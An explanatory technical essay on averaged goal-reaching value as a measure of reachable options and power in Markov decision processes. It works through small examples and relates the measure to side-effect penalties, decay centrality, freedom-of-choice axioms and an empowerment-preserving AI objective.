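# Averaged goal-reaching value as a measure of reachable options and power

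## Background: goals, rewards and value

The averaged goal-reaching value measures how much an agent could bring about from its current situation, whatever its goals. It can be used to compare how much different situations allow an agent to do without knowing what the agent wants. People often make such comparisons. For example, a prisoner outside the cell can do more than one still inside, whatever either of them plans to do. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) starts from the same idea, adopting from philosophy the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Calculating power in this sense requires a model of situations and goals. The measure takes this model from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science concerned with agents that learn to act from rewards.

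### States, actions and value

Suppose someone is at home in a flat where a kitchen and a study open off the hall. The front door leads from the hall to the street and locks behind anyone who leaves, and the key is lost. The person can stay where they are or walk through any adjoining door, except that they can't get back in from the street. This can be modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the person is the agent, the four places are the states, and staying or moving are the actions. Transition probabilities give, for each state and action, the chance of being in each state one step later. The Markov assumption is that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent also sees which state it is in. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats this as a simplification, since an agent in a maze, for example, may see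 only what is in front of it.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, such as "from the hall go to the kitchen, and in the kitchen stay". Judging a policy requires a reward, which is a number the agent receives depending on its state, and a way to add up rewards that arrive at different times. Usually, each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, so a reward of 1 after n steps counts as γⁿ. In Murphy's example with γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches its reward in 15 steps gets 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps gets 0.84. Discounting favours policies that reach rewards sooner, and it keeps the total finite when there is no time limit.

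Murphy also interprets γ as the probability that the process continues at each step, so it ends with probability 1 − γ. Then γⁿ is the probability that the agent is still going after n steps. At γ = 0.9, the agent can expect to last about ten steps.

The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the policy earns from there, averaged over the possible outcomes in proportion to their probability. Say the study door sticks, and opens only half the time one tries it, and the reward is 1 for getting into the study. Call the value of the hall v. Each try takes a step, which multiplies everything by 0.9. Half the time the person is then in the study with the reward in hand, and half the time still in the hall, where the prospect is again v. So v = 0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × v), which gives about 0.818. (The average number of tries is two, and 0.9² is 0.81. Averaging the discounted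 rewards is not quite the same as discounting the average delay.)

The optimal value of a state is the highest value that any policy can achieve from it. It depends on the transitions, the reward and the discount factor, but not on whether anyone follows or knows the best policy.

### One function for every goal

A goal-conditioned value function takes a state and a goal, and returns the value of that state to an agent with that goal. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained a single function of this kind to generalise over both states and goals. Goals can take many forms, but the most common choice is to let every state be a possible goal. The reward can then be a simple indicator reward, which is 1 at the goal state and 0 everywhere else. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GCHR*, point out that with this reward nobody has to design a distance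 measure or add intermediate rewards. The environment stays the same for every goal, and only the location of the reward changes.

The flat has four states and four goals, so the function fits in a table. In this table, γ is 0.9, the study door works, and the agent gets its reward once, when it reaches the goal. Each entry is the highest value that any policy can achieve.

| Person is in | Goal: hall | Goal: kitchen | Goal: study | Goal: street |
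|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Kitchen | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Study | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Street | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Someone in the street whose goal is to be in the street does perfectly well, and better than someone in the hall with the same goal. The street looks bad only when value is averaged over all the goals in the row.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) use indicator rewards to discourage an agent from causing needless damage. They expect these simple goals to cover many complex tasks, because complex tasks often break down into simple ones. For example, an agent that leaves two vases intact can also do a task that needs both. They do not prove this, however, and a list of indicator rewards may not cover much of what an agent could want.

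The ICLR blog post *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals* proves that any problem of maximising discounted reward is equivalent to a problem of reaching one goal. The proof adds two states to the MDP, success and failure. At each step the agent continues with probability γ. Otherwise it moves to success with probability equal to the reward for that step (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), and to failure if not. The policy most likely to end in success is then the one that earns the most discounted reward in the original problem. But the success state is specific to one reward function, and an average over the rooms of the flat does not include it. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that reaching rooms covers everything a tenant might care about.

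### Two ways to pay for a goal

The table follows the first-arrival convention, which pays the agent once, when it first reaches the goal. Let N be the number of steps until the agent first stands in goal g. N is 0 if the agent is there already, and if it never arrives the reward counts as 0. The optimal goal-reaching value from state s is then

V_first(s, g) = max_π E[γ^N]

where E stands for the probability-weighted average and max_π for the best result over all policies π. Krakovna and colleagues use this form. If γ is the chance of surviving each step, V_first is an ordinary probability: the agent's best chance of getting to g before time runs out.

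The per-step convention pays 1 for every step that the agent spends at the goal:

V_step(s, g) = max_π E[Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = g)]

Here sₜ is the state at step t, counting from t = 0, and 1(sₜ = g) equals 1 when the agent is at the goal and 0 otherwise. Turner and colleagues add up rewards in this way. In their example, an agent with an indicator reward does best by travelling to the goal and staying there.

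In the flat, the choice between first-arrival and per-step value doesn't affect any comparison. Under the per-step convention, someone who stays in the kitchen forever collects 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so every entry in the table is multiplied by ten. The choice can matter when the agent cannot stay at the goal. Suppose the kitchen fills with smoke, so that anyone who enters must return to the hall at the next step. Seen from the hall, the kitchen's first-arrival value is still 0.9, but its per-step value drops from 9 to about 4.7 because the person can be there only every other step. First-arrival value suits goals such as posting a letter, which requires reaching the postbox once, and per-step value suits goals such as keeping warm, which requires staying by the fire.

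Yu, Burgess and colleagues (2023) describe the same contrast in *Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration* as reaching a goal quickly versus reaching it frequently. They compare two ways to record where a fixed policy leads. The successor representation counts every visit to a state, discounted by its delay. The first-occupancy representation, introduced by Moskovitz and colleagues in *A First-Occupancy Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, counts only the first visit, which suits a reward that can be collected only once.

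Lei and colleagues remove the difference by assuming that each goal is absorbing, so an agent that reaches it stays there whatever it does and keeps receiving the reward. The per-step value is then exactly 1/(1 − γ) times the first-arrival value, even in a stochastic environment. However, each goal now has its own slightly altered environment, in which the agent can stay in a state it might otherwise have to leave.

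Occupancy is the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state. For a policy that starts in s, its occupancy of g is

(1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = g)

where P(sₜ = g) is the probability of being in g at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. A person who walks from the hall to the kitchen and stays has an occupancy of 0.1 in the hall and 0.9 in the kitchen. Divide a policy's occupancy of a goal by 1 − γ, and the result is its per-step value for that goal. The identity is standard in current work; *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) has it with occupancy under the name "normalized successor measure". The bookkeeping varies from author to author. Turner and colleagues omit the factor 1 − γ, and others start the clock at the next step instead of the present one. (Lei and colleagues do, and their shares add up to γ, not to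 the 1 that they state.)

### A separate policy for each goal

The averaged goal-reaching value of a state is the average of its row in the table. With equal weight on all four goals, the hall scores 0.925, the kitchen and the study 0.88 each, and the street 0.25. Each average is in effect a discounted count of the states reachable from that state.

One finds the best policy for each goal separately and then averages the values, because averaging first can change the result. No single policy earns 0.9 for both the kitchen and the street, since the person cannot walk through two doors at once. The hall still gets 0.9 for each goal because the person could take the right door for either one.

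Krakovna and colleagues compute a separate optimal policy for every goal state before they average, and Turner and colleagues likewise put the maximum inside the average. This order matters under the per-step convention, because a single policy chosen for its average over all goals would score the same from every starting place. A person is always somewhere, so occupancies add up to 1 under any policy. Any one policy's values for the four goals therefore add up to 10 and average 2.5, from both the hall and the street. When a policy is chosen separately for each goal, the hall's average rises to 9.25 and the street's stays at 2.5.

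### What an agent could do and what it will do

The goals in the average are hypothetical. The hall scores 0.925 even if the person in it only wants tea, goes to the kitchen and never enters the study. We can work out what the person could do from the transitions, the discount factor and a weighted list of goals, but to predict what they will do, we need their actual goal and some idea of how competently they pursue it.

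Philosophers similarly distinguish having an ability from exercising it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a person who may have the ability to raise an arm while the arm hangs still. Its leading example of a theory of ability is the "conditional analysis", on which someone has the ability to do a thing if and only if they would do it if they tried. The optimal goal-reaching value has much the same form, with "tried" replaced by "held this goal and followed the best policy for it". It also comes in degrees. For an agent with one throw of a die, the value for the goal of rolling a six is one-sixth before any discount.

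Optimal value, however, measures what the environment permits to an agent that already knows how the environment works. If a room contains a combination safe, for example, some policy dials the right number, so an open safe counts as within easy reach, even for a person who does not know the combination and would try all afternoon without success.

The entry also separates general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player has the general ability to serve even when miles from any court, and also has the specific ability when standing at the service line with a racquet and a ball. In an MDP, this difference becomes one of distance, since the player far from the court can still serve, but only later, so the value of serving is discounted.

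Turner and colleagues cite a book by Faridun Sattarov for their view of power. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Power and Technology*, reports that Sattarov distinguishes "power over", which occurs in episodes, from "power to", which is a disposition, in the way that a literate person has the ability to read even when asleep. The reviewer finds little in the book beyond paraphrase of other people's work, so the citation is better evidence that others hold the view than that it is right. Sattarov also does not present "power to" as the only correct analysis. A measure built on "power to" alone may miss much of what people mean when they call someone powerful, including command over others.

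There are several ways to measure an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals. One is to count the goals it could reach, possibly giving less weight to distant ones. The averaged goal-reaching value is a measure of this kind. Turner and colleagues' POWER instead averages the agent's optimal value over many reward functions of all kinds. Empowerment doesn't refer to goals and measures how much information the agent's choice of actions can carry into its future state.

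## Why the average counts reachable states

In a world without chance, anyone who knows the distances between states can work out the averaged goal-reaching value. Take a single goal g first, under the first-arrival convention, and write T for the arrival time, so that N can stand for the number of states. If every action has one certain outcome, the agent can plan its whole journey in advance, and because γ^T shrinks as T grows, it does best by taking the shortest route. Let d(s, g) be the number of steps on that route. Then

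V_first(s, g) = γ^d(s,g)

or 0 if there is no route at all. The identity also works backwards. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) treats learning the value and learning the distance as the same problem, since d is the base-γ logarithm of the value.

Now let every one of the N states be the goal in turn, and average. Goals at the same distance contribute the same amount, so they can go into the sum together. If n_k(s) is the number of states exactly k steps from s, then

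average(s) = (1/N) · Σ_k n_k(s) · γ^k

The k = 0 term comes from the state the agent is already in, which always contributes 1. Unreachable states contribute 0. The sum is the discounted count of reachable states, and the average is that count divided by N. The average therefore depends on how the modeller has divided the world into states.

Consider a hall with three rooms off it. The doors between the hall and the rooms work both ways. A trapdoor in the hall floor drops into a pit, and nobody gets out of the pit. Nobody can stand still either, except in the pit: a person in a room must go back to the hall, and a person in the hall must enter a room or drop. (The ban on standing still makes no difference until the reward convention changes.)

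From the hall, the other four places are each one step away, so the average is (1 + 4γ)/5. From a room, the hall is one step away and the other two rooms and the pit are two steps away, so the average is (1 + γ + 3γ²)/5. From the pit, no other place can be reached, so the average is 1/5.

| Person is in | Places 0, 1 and 2 steps away | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1, 4, 0 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 1 |
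| A room | 1, 1, 3 | 0.45 | 0.866 | 1 |
| Pit | 1, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

### What the discount does to the count

As γ nears 1, distance stops mattering and the average approaches the fraction of all states that are reachable. Only the present state counts as γ nears 0, so the average approaches 1/N from every state.

Another way of writing the sum makes the word "count" more literal. Let C_k(s) be the number of states within k steps of s. Then

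Σ_k n_k(s) · γ^k = (1 − γ) · Σ_k γ^k · C_k(s)

If γ is the chance of surviving each step, (1 − γ)γ^k is the probability of lasting exactly k more steps. The discounted count is therefore the expected number of states an agent can reach when it doesn't know how many steps it has left. Suppose a person is in one of five places, a room, and γ = 0.9. With probability 0.1 they have no steps left and can reach only the room. With probability 0.09 they have one step left and can reach two places, including the room. With probability 0.81 they have at least two steps left and can reach all five. The expected number is 0.1 + 0.18 + 4.05 = 4.33, and dividing by the five places gives an average of 0.866.

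Network economists measure how central a person is in a social network with decay centrality, which is almost the same sum but leaves out the starting point. *How do centrality measures choose the root of trees?* (2021) gives it in the grouped form, multiplying the number of nodes at each distance by a power of the decay factor and adding the results. According to *Centrality Measures in Networks* (2016), decay centrality measures the size of the connected part of the network containing the node when the decay factor is near 1, and becomes proportional to the number of direct neighbours when it is near 0.

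Many nodes tie in those limits, and Tsakas (2016), in *On Decay Centrality*, worked out how they rank near them. At low decay factors, the node with more neighbours ranks higher. If two nodes have the same number of neighbours, the one with more nodes at distance two ranks higher, and so on outwards. At high decay factors, in a network where every node can reach every other, the node with the smaller total distance to the others ranks higher. Similarly, the hall and the rooms tie in the limit because each reaches all five places, but just below the limit the hall ranks higher because its total distance is 4, against 7 for each room.

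Between the extremes, the ranking of two states can depend on γ. Suppose one state is a landing with three cupboards one step away and nothing beyond them, and the other is the near end of a one-way corridor with six more places in single file. At γ = 0.5, the landing's count is 2.5 and the corridor's is 1.98. At γ = 0.9, the landing's is 3.7 and the corridor's is 5.2. The order flips at about γ = 0.71. There is a fact about which order is right if γ is a real chance of survival, but not if it is only a convenient number. In the latter case, anyone reporting that one state has more reachable options than another should state the discount.

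Some comparisons hold at every discount. Tsakas proved that, in networks whose links all work in both directions, one node ranks above another whatever the decay factor if it has at least as many nodes within k steps for every k, and strictly more for some k. The formula with C_k extends this result to one-way doors, because the sum increases with each C_k. The hall has 1, 5 and 5 places within zero, one and two steps, a room has 1, 2 and 5, and the pit has 1, 1 and 1, so the order of hall, room and pit does not depend on γ.

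In Tsakas's simulations of random networks, when the discount factor was below some threshold, the most central node was nearly always one with the most neighbours. Above the threshold, it was nearly always one with the smallest total distance to the other nodes. A threshold of 0.5 was a good rule of thumb. Discount factors in reinforcement learning are usually 0.9 or more, so the count mostly depends on how many states an agent can reach and how close together they are, and only slightly on how many exits the current state has.

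Moving one step can change the average only so much, unless the step is hard to undo. An agent going from s to g can always travel by way of some third state w, so its value is at least as good as that detour:

V_first(s, g) ≥ V_first(s, w) · V_first(w, g)

*GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) builds a learning method on this inequality. Averaging both sides over g shows that the average at s is at least V_first(s, w) times the average at w. A room is one step from the hall, so its average must be at least 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.828. If the agent can make a move in one step and undo it in one step, the averages before and after differ by at most a factor of γ. A fall from 0.92 to 0.2 in one step, as from the hall to the pit, can happen only if getting back is slow or impossible. But a move that is slow or impossible to undo doesn't always lower the average much. For example, a one-way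 door between two large districts may cut the agent off from only a few places.

### Future tasks and relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues put this average into an agent's reward in 2020. They imagine that when the agent finishes its present task it will get another, so far unknown, in the same environment and starting from wherever the first one left things. To make the agent care about that second task, they add an auxiliary reward:

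r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ_i F(i) · V_i*(s)

Here V_i*(s) is the first-arrival value of goal i, and F(i) is the probability that goal i is the next task. The paper sets F(i) to 1/N for every state, so the sum equals the discounted count divided by N. D(s) is 1 if the present task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise, because the paper treats 1 − γ as the chance that the task is cut short at each step. β sets how much the future task matters relative to the present one. In the paper's gridworld tests, the reward kept agents from breaking a vase on the way to a goal. If all the probability is on the agent's starting state, the formula becomes a reward for reversibility.

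The formula doesn't require uniform goals, or even the agent's own goals. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) replace F with a probability distribution over arbitrary value functions, which may belong to other agents who will use the environment later. They also try the minimum in place of the average. For indicator goals in the house, the minimum is 0.9 in the hall, 0.81 in a room and 0 in the pit. The minimum is 0 whenever a goal is out of reach, so it is the same for a person who has lost one room as for a person who has lost them all.

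An earlier penalty for side effects had a similar defect. It measured how hard it would be to get back to a baseline state, such as the state that would have resulted from doing nothing, and it hit its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change. An agent that had broken one vase had no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, replaced it with a measure that looks at every state. For a current state s and a baseline state b, relative reachability is

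d_RR(s; b) = (1/N) · Σ_g max(V_first(b, g) − V_first(s, g), 0)

The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all goals, with gains counted as zero. Suppose the baseline is the hall and the person has dropped into the pit. They have lost 1 for the hall and 0.9 for each room, and gained 0.1 for the pit. The penalty is 3.7/5 = 0.74. Subtracting the gain from the losses would give 3.6/5 = 0.72, which is the difference between the two averages.

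Ignoring gains has a bigger effect when the agent swaps one set of options for another. The 2018 paper works through an environment with two vases and four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With only the first vase broken, an agent can reach two states, the present one and the one with both broken, so its discounted count is 1 + γ. The count is the same with only the second broken, so comparing the totals would show no difference. If only the second vase is broken in the baseline and the agent is in the state with only the first broken, relative reachability gives a penalty of ¼, because the agent can no longer reach the baseline state. If both vases are intact in the baseline, the penalty is (1 + γ)/4, which tends to ½ as γ approaches 1.

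In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues also proposed a version of the future-task reward that rewards a goal only when a second, imaginary agent starting from the baseline has reached it too. If the environment has no randomness, the value of each goal is then the smaller of V_first(s, g) and V_first(b, g). Averaged over goals, this equals the baseline's average minus the relative reachability penalty. In the house it is 0.92 − 0.74 = 0.18, because the pit is the only place that both a person in the hall and a person in the pit can reach. The baseline's average doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the agent can raise this reward only by lowering the penalty.

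### Other ways of paying for the goal

The per-step convention also pays for later visits to the goal. Let c be the fewest steps in which it can return to the goal after a visit, with c = 1 if it can simply stay. Its visits then fall at steps d, d + c, d + 2c and so on, and the discounted total is

V_step(s, g) = γ^d / (1 − γ^c)

If the agent can never return to the goal, it gets a single reward worth γ^d. Multiplying the values by 1 − γ restores the earlier scale, on which a goal where the agent can stay counts for γ^d. At γ = 0.9, a goal that the agent can revisit every other step counts for 0.526 times as much, and a goal that it can visit only once counts for 0.1 times as much.

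In the house, only the pit allows staying put. The hall and the rooms all have c = 2. From the hall, the pit now contributes 0.9 and each room 0.474, so the pit adds nearly as much as two rooms. The hall's average drops from 0.92 to 0.569.

| Person is in | First arrival | Per step, times 1 − γ | Cost of 1 per step until arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.92 | 0.569 | −0.8 |
| A room | 0.866 | 0.533 | −1.34 |
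| Pit | 0.2 | 0.2 | −8 |

A lemma in *Learning Temporal Distances* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows that this pattern is general and holds even when chance is involved. The occupancy of g, starting from s, equals E[γ^T] times the occupancy of g starting from g itself. The second factor doesn't depend on where the agent starts, so the per-step average is the first-arrival average with unequal weights on the goals, with more weight on those where the agent can stay. If the agent can stay in every state, the weights are equal and the conventions agree. The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues includes a proof that the conventions always agree, but the proof gives reward at every step after arrival and so assumes that the agent can stay, which isn't true in the house.

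The choice between the first-arrival and per-step counts can also reverse a ranking. In a ring of five rooms with one-way doors, where nobody can stop, a person has nothing to decide. A person on a landing that leads to two rooms must enter one, can stay there for good, and can't return to the landing. At γ = 0.9, the first-arrival count is 4.1 on the ring and 2.8 on the landing. After multiplying by 1 − γ, the per-step count on the ring is 1, because only one course of events is possible and its occupancies add up to 1. On the landing it is 1.9.

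This is a fair argument for using the per-step convention to measure power, because first arrival credits the person on the ring with places they will pass through whether or not they want to. But the per-step convention undervalues goals that take a single visit, such as posting a letter. A ranking that depends on which convention the modeller chose is probably not very reliable.

A third common convention charges the agent 1 for every step before it arrives. The total cost of a journey of d steps is 1 + γ + … + γ^(d−1), so the value is

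(γ^d − 1) / (1 − γ)

This is the first-arrival value minus 1, divided by a positive constant, so both values rank states in the same order. An unreachable goal has a value of −1/(1 − γ), or −10 at γ = 0.9, the same as walking forever. In *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2025) list both formulas and invert each to recover the same distance d.

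The values can differ in how hard they are to learn. Koenig and Simmons, in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that penalising each action, or changing the initial estimates, is enough to make goal-directed Q-learning (a standard learning algorithm) tractable. Learned values can also imply wrong distances between states, which affects the count. Opryshko and colleagues converted the values learned by several agents into distances and checked whether the distance from one state to another ever exceeded the distance by way of a third. Such violations averaged at most 3.1 steps among states that were close together but more than 570 steps over all triples of states, so many of the long distances must be wrong. A count with γ close to 1 gives those long distances considerable weight.

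The agreement between the cost convention and first arrival depends on discounting. At γ = 1 the costs are plain travel times, which average 0.8 steps from the hall and 1.4 from a room, but are infinite on average from the pit. A single unreachable goal makes the average infinite, so the undiscounted cost cannot distinguish a state that cannot reach one goal from a state that cannot reach a thousand. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) addresses the same problem in planning for a single goal. If every policy runs some risk of a dead end, every policy has infinite expected cost, so expected cost cannot rank them. One of the paper's remedies is a finite penalty for dead ends. Discounting automatically gives a finite penalty of 1/(1 − γ).

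### When outcomes are uncertain

When outcomes are random, the arrival time T is random too, and the value E[γ^T] combines how likely the agent is to arrive with how long it will take. Suppose the hall floor is slippery, and one attempt in ten to enter a room ends in the pit. Seen from the hall, each room now has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the same as a room that the person could reach for certain in two steps. The hall's average falls from 0.92 to 0.866, which is also the average for a room in the dry house, so you can't tell from the average alone whether it is lower because of danger or distance.

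Krakovna and colleagues proved in the 2018 paper that as γ approaches 1, the value of a goal approaches the highest probability of ever reaching it. For any fixed policy, γ^T tends to 1 on runs that arrive and stays at 0 on runs that don't, so its average tends to the probability of arrival. That average never falls as γ rises, so choosing the best policy before or after taking the limit gives the same answer. In the limit, the slippery hall scores 0.94 and a room in the dry house scores 1.

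Chowdhury and colleagues give an example in which an agent is certain to reach the goal, but the number of steps varies. Its only action is equally likely to take it to a place one step from the goal or to the start of a ten-step corridor leading there. At γ = 0.99 the value is ½γ² + ½γ¹¹ = 0.938, the same as for a certain journey of 6.4 steps, which is close to the average of 6.5. The shortest route takes two steps and would have a value of 0.980 if it were certain. The goal's effective distance also depends on the discount. At γ = 0.5 the slow branch contributes almost nothing, and the value is the same as for a certain journey of three steps.

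A map of possible moves is therefore not enough to count reachable states. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that using the shortest possible route overstates the value, unless some policy is sure to complete that route on time. They also show that a learning rule that links recorded moves, as if the agent could repeat each one at will, converges on the overstated value, and that more data doesn't help. The count keeps the same form if each distance is replaced by the effective distance, which is the base-γ logarithm of the value. Myers and colleagues prove that distances of this kind obey the triangle inequality even when outcomes are random, so a detour is never shorter than the direct trip.

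Uncertainty also means the best policy for a goal can change with γ. Kolobov and colleagues describe someone who remembers, on the day of a concert in another city, that they have a ticket. A business jet would almost certainly get them there, at great expense. A scheduled flight is much cheaper, but they may miss the connection. If they would lose only the price of the ticket by missing the concert, they should take the scheduled flight. For climbers on Everest, who may die if they fail, Kolobov and colleagues first maximise the probability of success, then use cost to choose among the policies that tie.

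The discount factor similarly trades reliability against speed. Suppose one route to a goal is certain and takes ten steps, and another takes two but fails for good one time in five. At γ = 0.9 the safe route is worth 0.349 and the risky one 0.648. At γ = 0.99 they are worth 0.904 and 0.784. The risky route is optimal when γ is below about 0.97. A low discount factor therefore shrinks the contribution of distant goals and can also make the optimal policy favor faster, riskier routes.

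### Why no single policy earns the average

As in the flat, the hall's average of 0.92 depends on choosing a separate policy for each goal. If the person had to commit to a plan before learning the goal, the best they could do would be to visit the rooms one by one, returning to the hall between them, and drop into the pit at the end. They would reach the five places at steps 0, 1, 3, 5 and 7, for an average of 0.74. This plan requires remembering which rooms they have already visited. A policy in the strict sense depends only on the present state, so it would send them through the same door every time unless it chose at random.

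The same obstacle arises in almost every environment. To earn γ^d for every goal at distance d, a single plan would have to put the agent in every state at distance k at step k. The agent can only be in one state at a time, so in a deterministic environment this requires at most one reachable state at each distance, as in a corridor where the agent starts at one end. Otherwise, the average is higher than any single plan can earn.

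An agent can still earn the average, in expectation, if it learns its goal before it has to move. Krakovna and colleagues imagine such a case, in which the next task is drawn at random after the present one ends. For the person in the hall, hearing the goal first is worth 0.18, the difference between 0.92 and 0.74. But the average counts each goal separately. For someone in the hall, a room and the pit each add 0.9 to the sum, even though a person who enters the pit first can never reach the room.

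## The case for counting attainable goals

A guest who can have tea or coffee has two options, although they will drink only one. The two drinks count separately, just as a room and the pit do for someone in the hall. Economists who study freedom of choice start from menus of this kind. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked when one menu offers at least as much freedom as another, if the person will take exactly one option from it. They proposed three axioms:

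- Indifference between no-choice situations: all menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them leaves the person anything to choose.
- Strict monotonicity: a menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Only one ranking satisfies all three axioms. In this ranking, the menu with more options offers more freedom, and menus of equal size tie. For example, the axioms imply that {tea, coffee} ties with {juice, water}. By the first axiom, {tea} ties with {juice}, and adding coffee to both shows that {tea, coffee} ties with {juice, coffee}. Likewise, {coffee} ties with {water}, and adding juice to both shows that {juice, coffee} ties with {juice, water}. Both original menus tie with {juice, coffee}, so they tie with each other. Larger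 menus of equal size also tie, because we can swap their options one at a time in the same way.

For menus of unequal size, strict monotonicity puts {tea, coffee} above {tea}. Adding juice to both puts {tea, coffee, juice} above {tea, juice}, and therefore above every other menu of two. In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) prove the general case by induction on menu size.

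Pattanaik and Xu call counting a "naive principle" in their own summary, and they did not conclude that freedom is a number of options. Van Hees (2004) reports in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that they saw the theorem as a sort of impossibility result and suggested giving up the independence axiom, which ignores how similar the options are. The theorem still helps the case for counting, because anyone who prefers another ranking has to say which axiom is wrong.

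A second theorem leads to counting. Barberà and colleagues report that Ok tried to define an equalising transfer of opportunities from a person with more of them to a person with fewer. Under the definitions Ok considered plausible, the only way to decide who has more is to count their options. Barberà and colleagues think counting is too crude, so they take this as bad news for measuring inequality.

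### Goals that are only partly within reach

Unlike options on a menu, which are all available immediately and with certainty, some goals in an MDP take longer to reach than others, and some attempts fail. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, extend the count to such goals. They want an AI system to be able to protect people's power without knowing what those people want. They developed the measure from one in Heitzig and Potham (2025), *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, where they chose parts of the formula for convenience or for the incentives it would give the system. In the 2026 paper, they derive most of the formula from axioms.

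A goal in their sense is a set of states in which some condition holds. "Being somewhere warm", for example, might hold in both the kitchen and the study. They require only that every state belongs to at least one goal. The capability C(s, g) then measures how well a person in state s would do at attaining goal g if they pursued it:

- C(s, g) = 1 if s is in g
- C(s, g) = 0 if the process has ended outside g
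- C(s, g) = γ · E[C(s′, g)] otherwise, where s′ is the next state

One computes it backwards from the goal, taking a weighted average where the next state is uncertain. The result is the discounted probability of attaining the goal. It differs from the first-arrival value in one respect apart from the wider notion of a goal: the expectation follows a model of how the person would behave, which need not be the best policy. (The proofs cover finite processes that never return to an earlier state. The flat fits this description if each state also records the time, and the clock stops eventually.)

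Heitzig and Potham give six axioms for capability. For example, capability must be 0 exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal, and below 1 until they attain it. The axioms narrow the formula to C(s, g) = F(E[f(C(s′, g))]) for some increasing functions f and F. They then take the simplest case, in which f leaves its input unchanged and F multiplies by γ, which they call a pragmatic choice. So the axioms allow capability to be a discounted probability but do not require it.

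### What each axiom contributes

Individual power combines a person's capabilities for all the goals into one number:

I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C(s, g)^ζ

Seven more axioms lead to this formula.

| Axiom | What it requires | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| I1 Neutrality | Only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to | The same function f for every goal |
| I2 Monotonicity | Power varies continuously and rises with each capability | Increasing functions |
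| I3 Independence | A goal that is equally attainable from two states doesn't affect which ranks higher | With I1 and I2, a sum: F(Σ f(C)) |
| I4 Unreachable goals | Adding a goal with capability 0 changes nothing | f(0) = 0, and the same formula for any number of goals |
| I5 Reliability | Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | f curves upwards |
| I6 Delay | Discounting all capabilities equally never changes a ranking | f is a power, C^ζ, and by I5 ζ is above 1 |
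| I7 Composition | The powers in two unconnected situations add up | F is a logarithm |

The sum comes from a theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu about preferences that satisfy a condition like I3. Axioms I1 to I3 correspond roughly to Pattanaik and Xu's. When a person can attain any of k goals with certainty and without delay, the formula gives log₂ k for any ζ, so it gives the same ranking of menus as their theorem.

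I6 excludes many formulas that look reasonable. If f(C) were C + C², a state with one certain goal would score 2, and a state with two goals of capability 0.6 each would score 1.92. A delay that halves every capability would change these scores to 0.75 and 0.78, so the second state would now rank higher even though the delay was the same for both. If f(C) is a power of C, the delay multiplies both scores by the same factor, so their order doesn't change.

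I7 gives the unit of measurement, the bit. Someone who can choose among four rooms and, separately, among eight radio stations has 4 × 8 = 32 combinations available, and the base-2 logarithm turns that product into a sum, 2 + 3 = 5 bits. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham called their choice of the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary", and I7 provides a reason for that choice.

Powers do not add up exactly when there is discounting, because the proof assumes that the capability for a combined goal is the product of the two separate capabilities. This is true of plain probabilities, but if a room and a station are each one discounted step away, the person can have both after one step, so the combined capability is γ, while the product is γ². At γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, the discrepancy is only about 0.03 bits for each step of shared delay, so the powers still add up approximately.

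Taking the logarithm does not change how two states rank, since it rises whenever the sum does, but it matters when averaging power over uncertain outcomes. Suppose a coin toss will leave a person with either four certain options or one. The average number of options is 2.5, which is more than a guaranteed two, but the average power is 1 bit, the same as for a guaranteed two.

### Certain goals and coin tosses

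The exponent ζ determines how much reliability matters. Suppose a house has two doors that each lead to a different room. In a second house, each door leads to one of two rooms of its own, depending on a coin toss, so there are four rooms and a person can reach any chosen one with probability 0.5. This example ignores the discount and counts only the rooms as goals.

| Situation | Best chance of each room | Power at ζ = 1 | Power at ζ = 2 |
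|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of two certain rooms | 1, 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Choice of two coin tosses | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| One certain room, no choice | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
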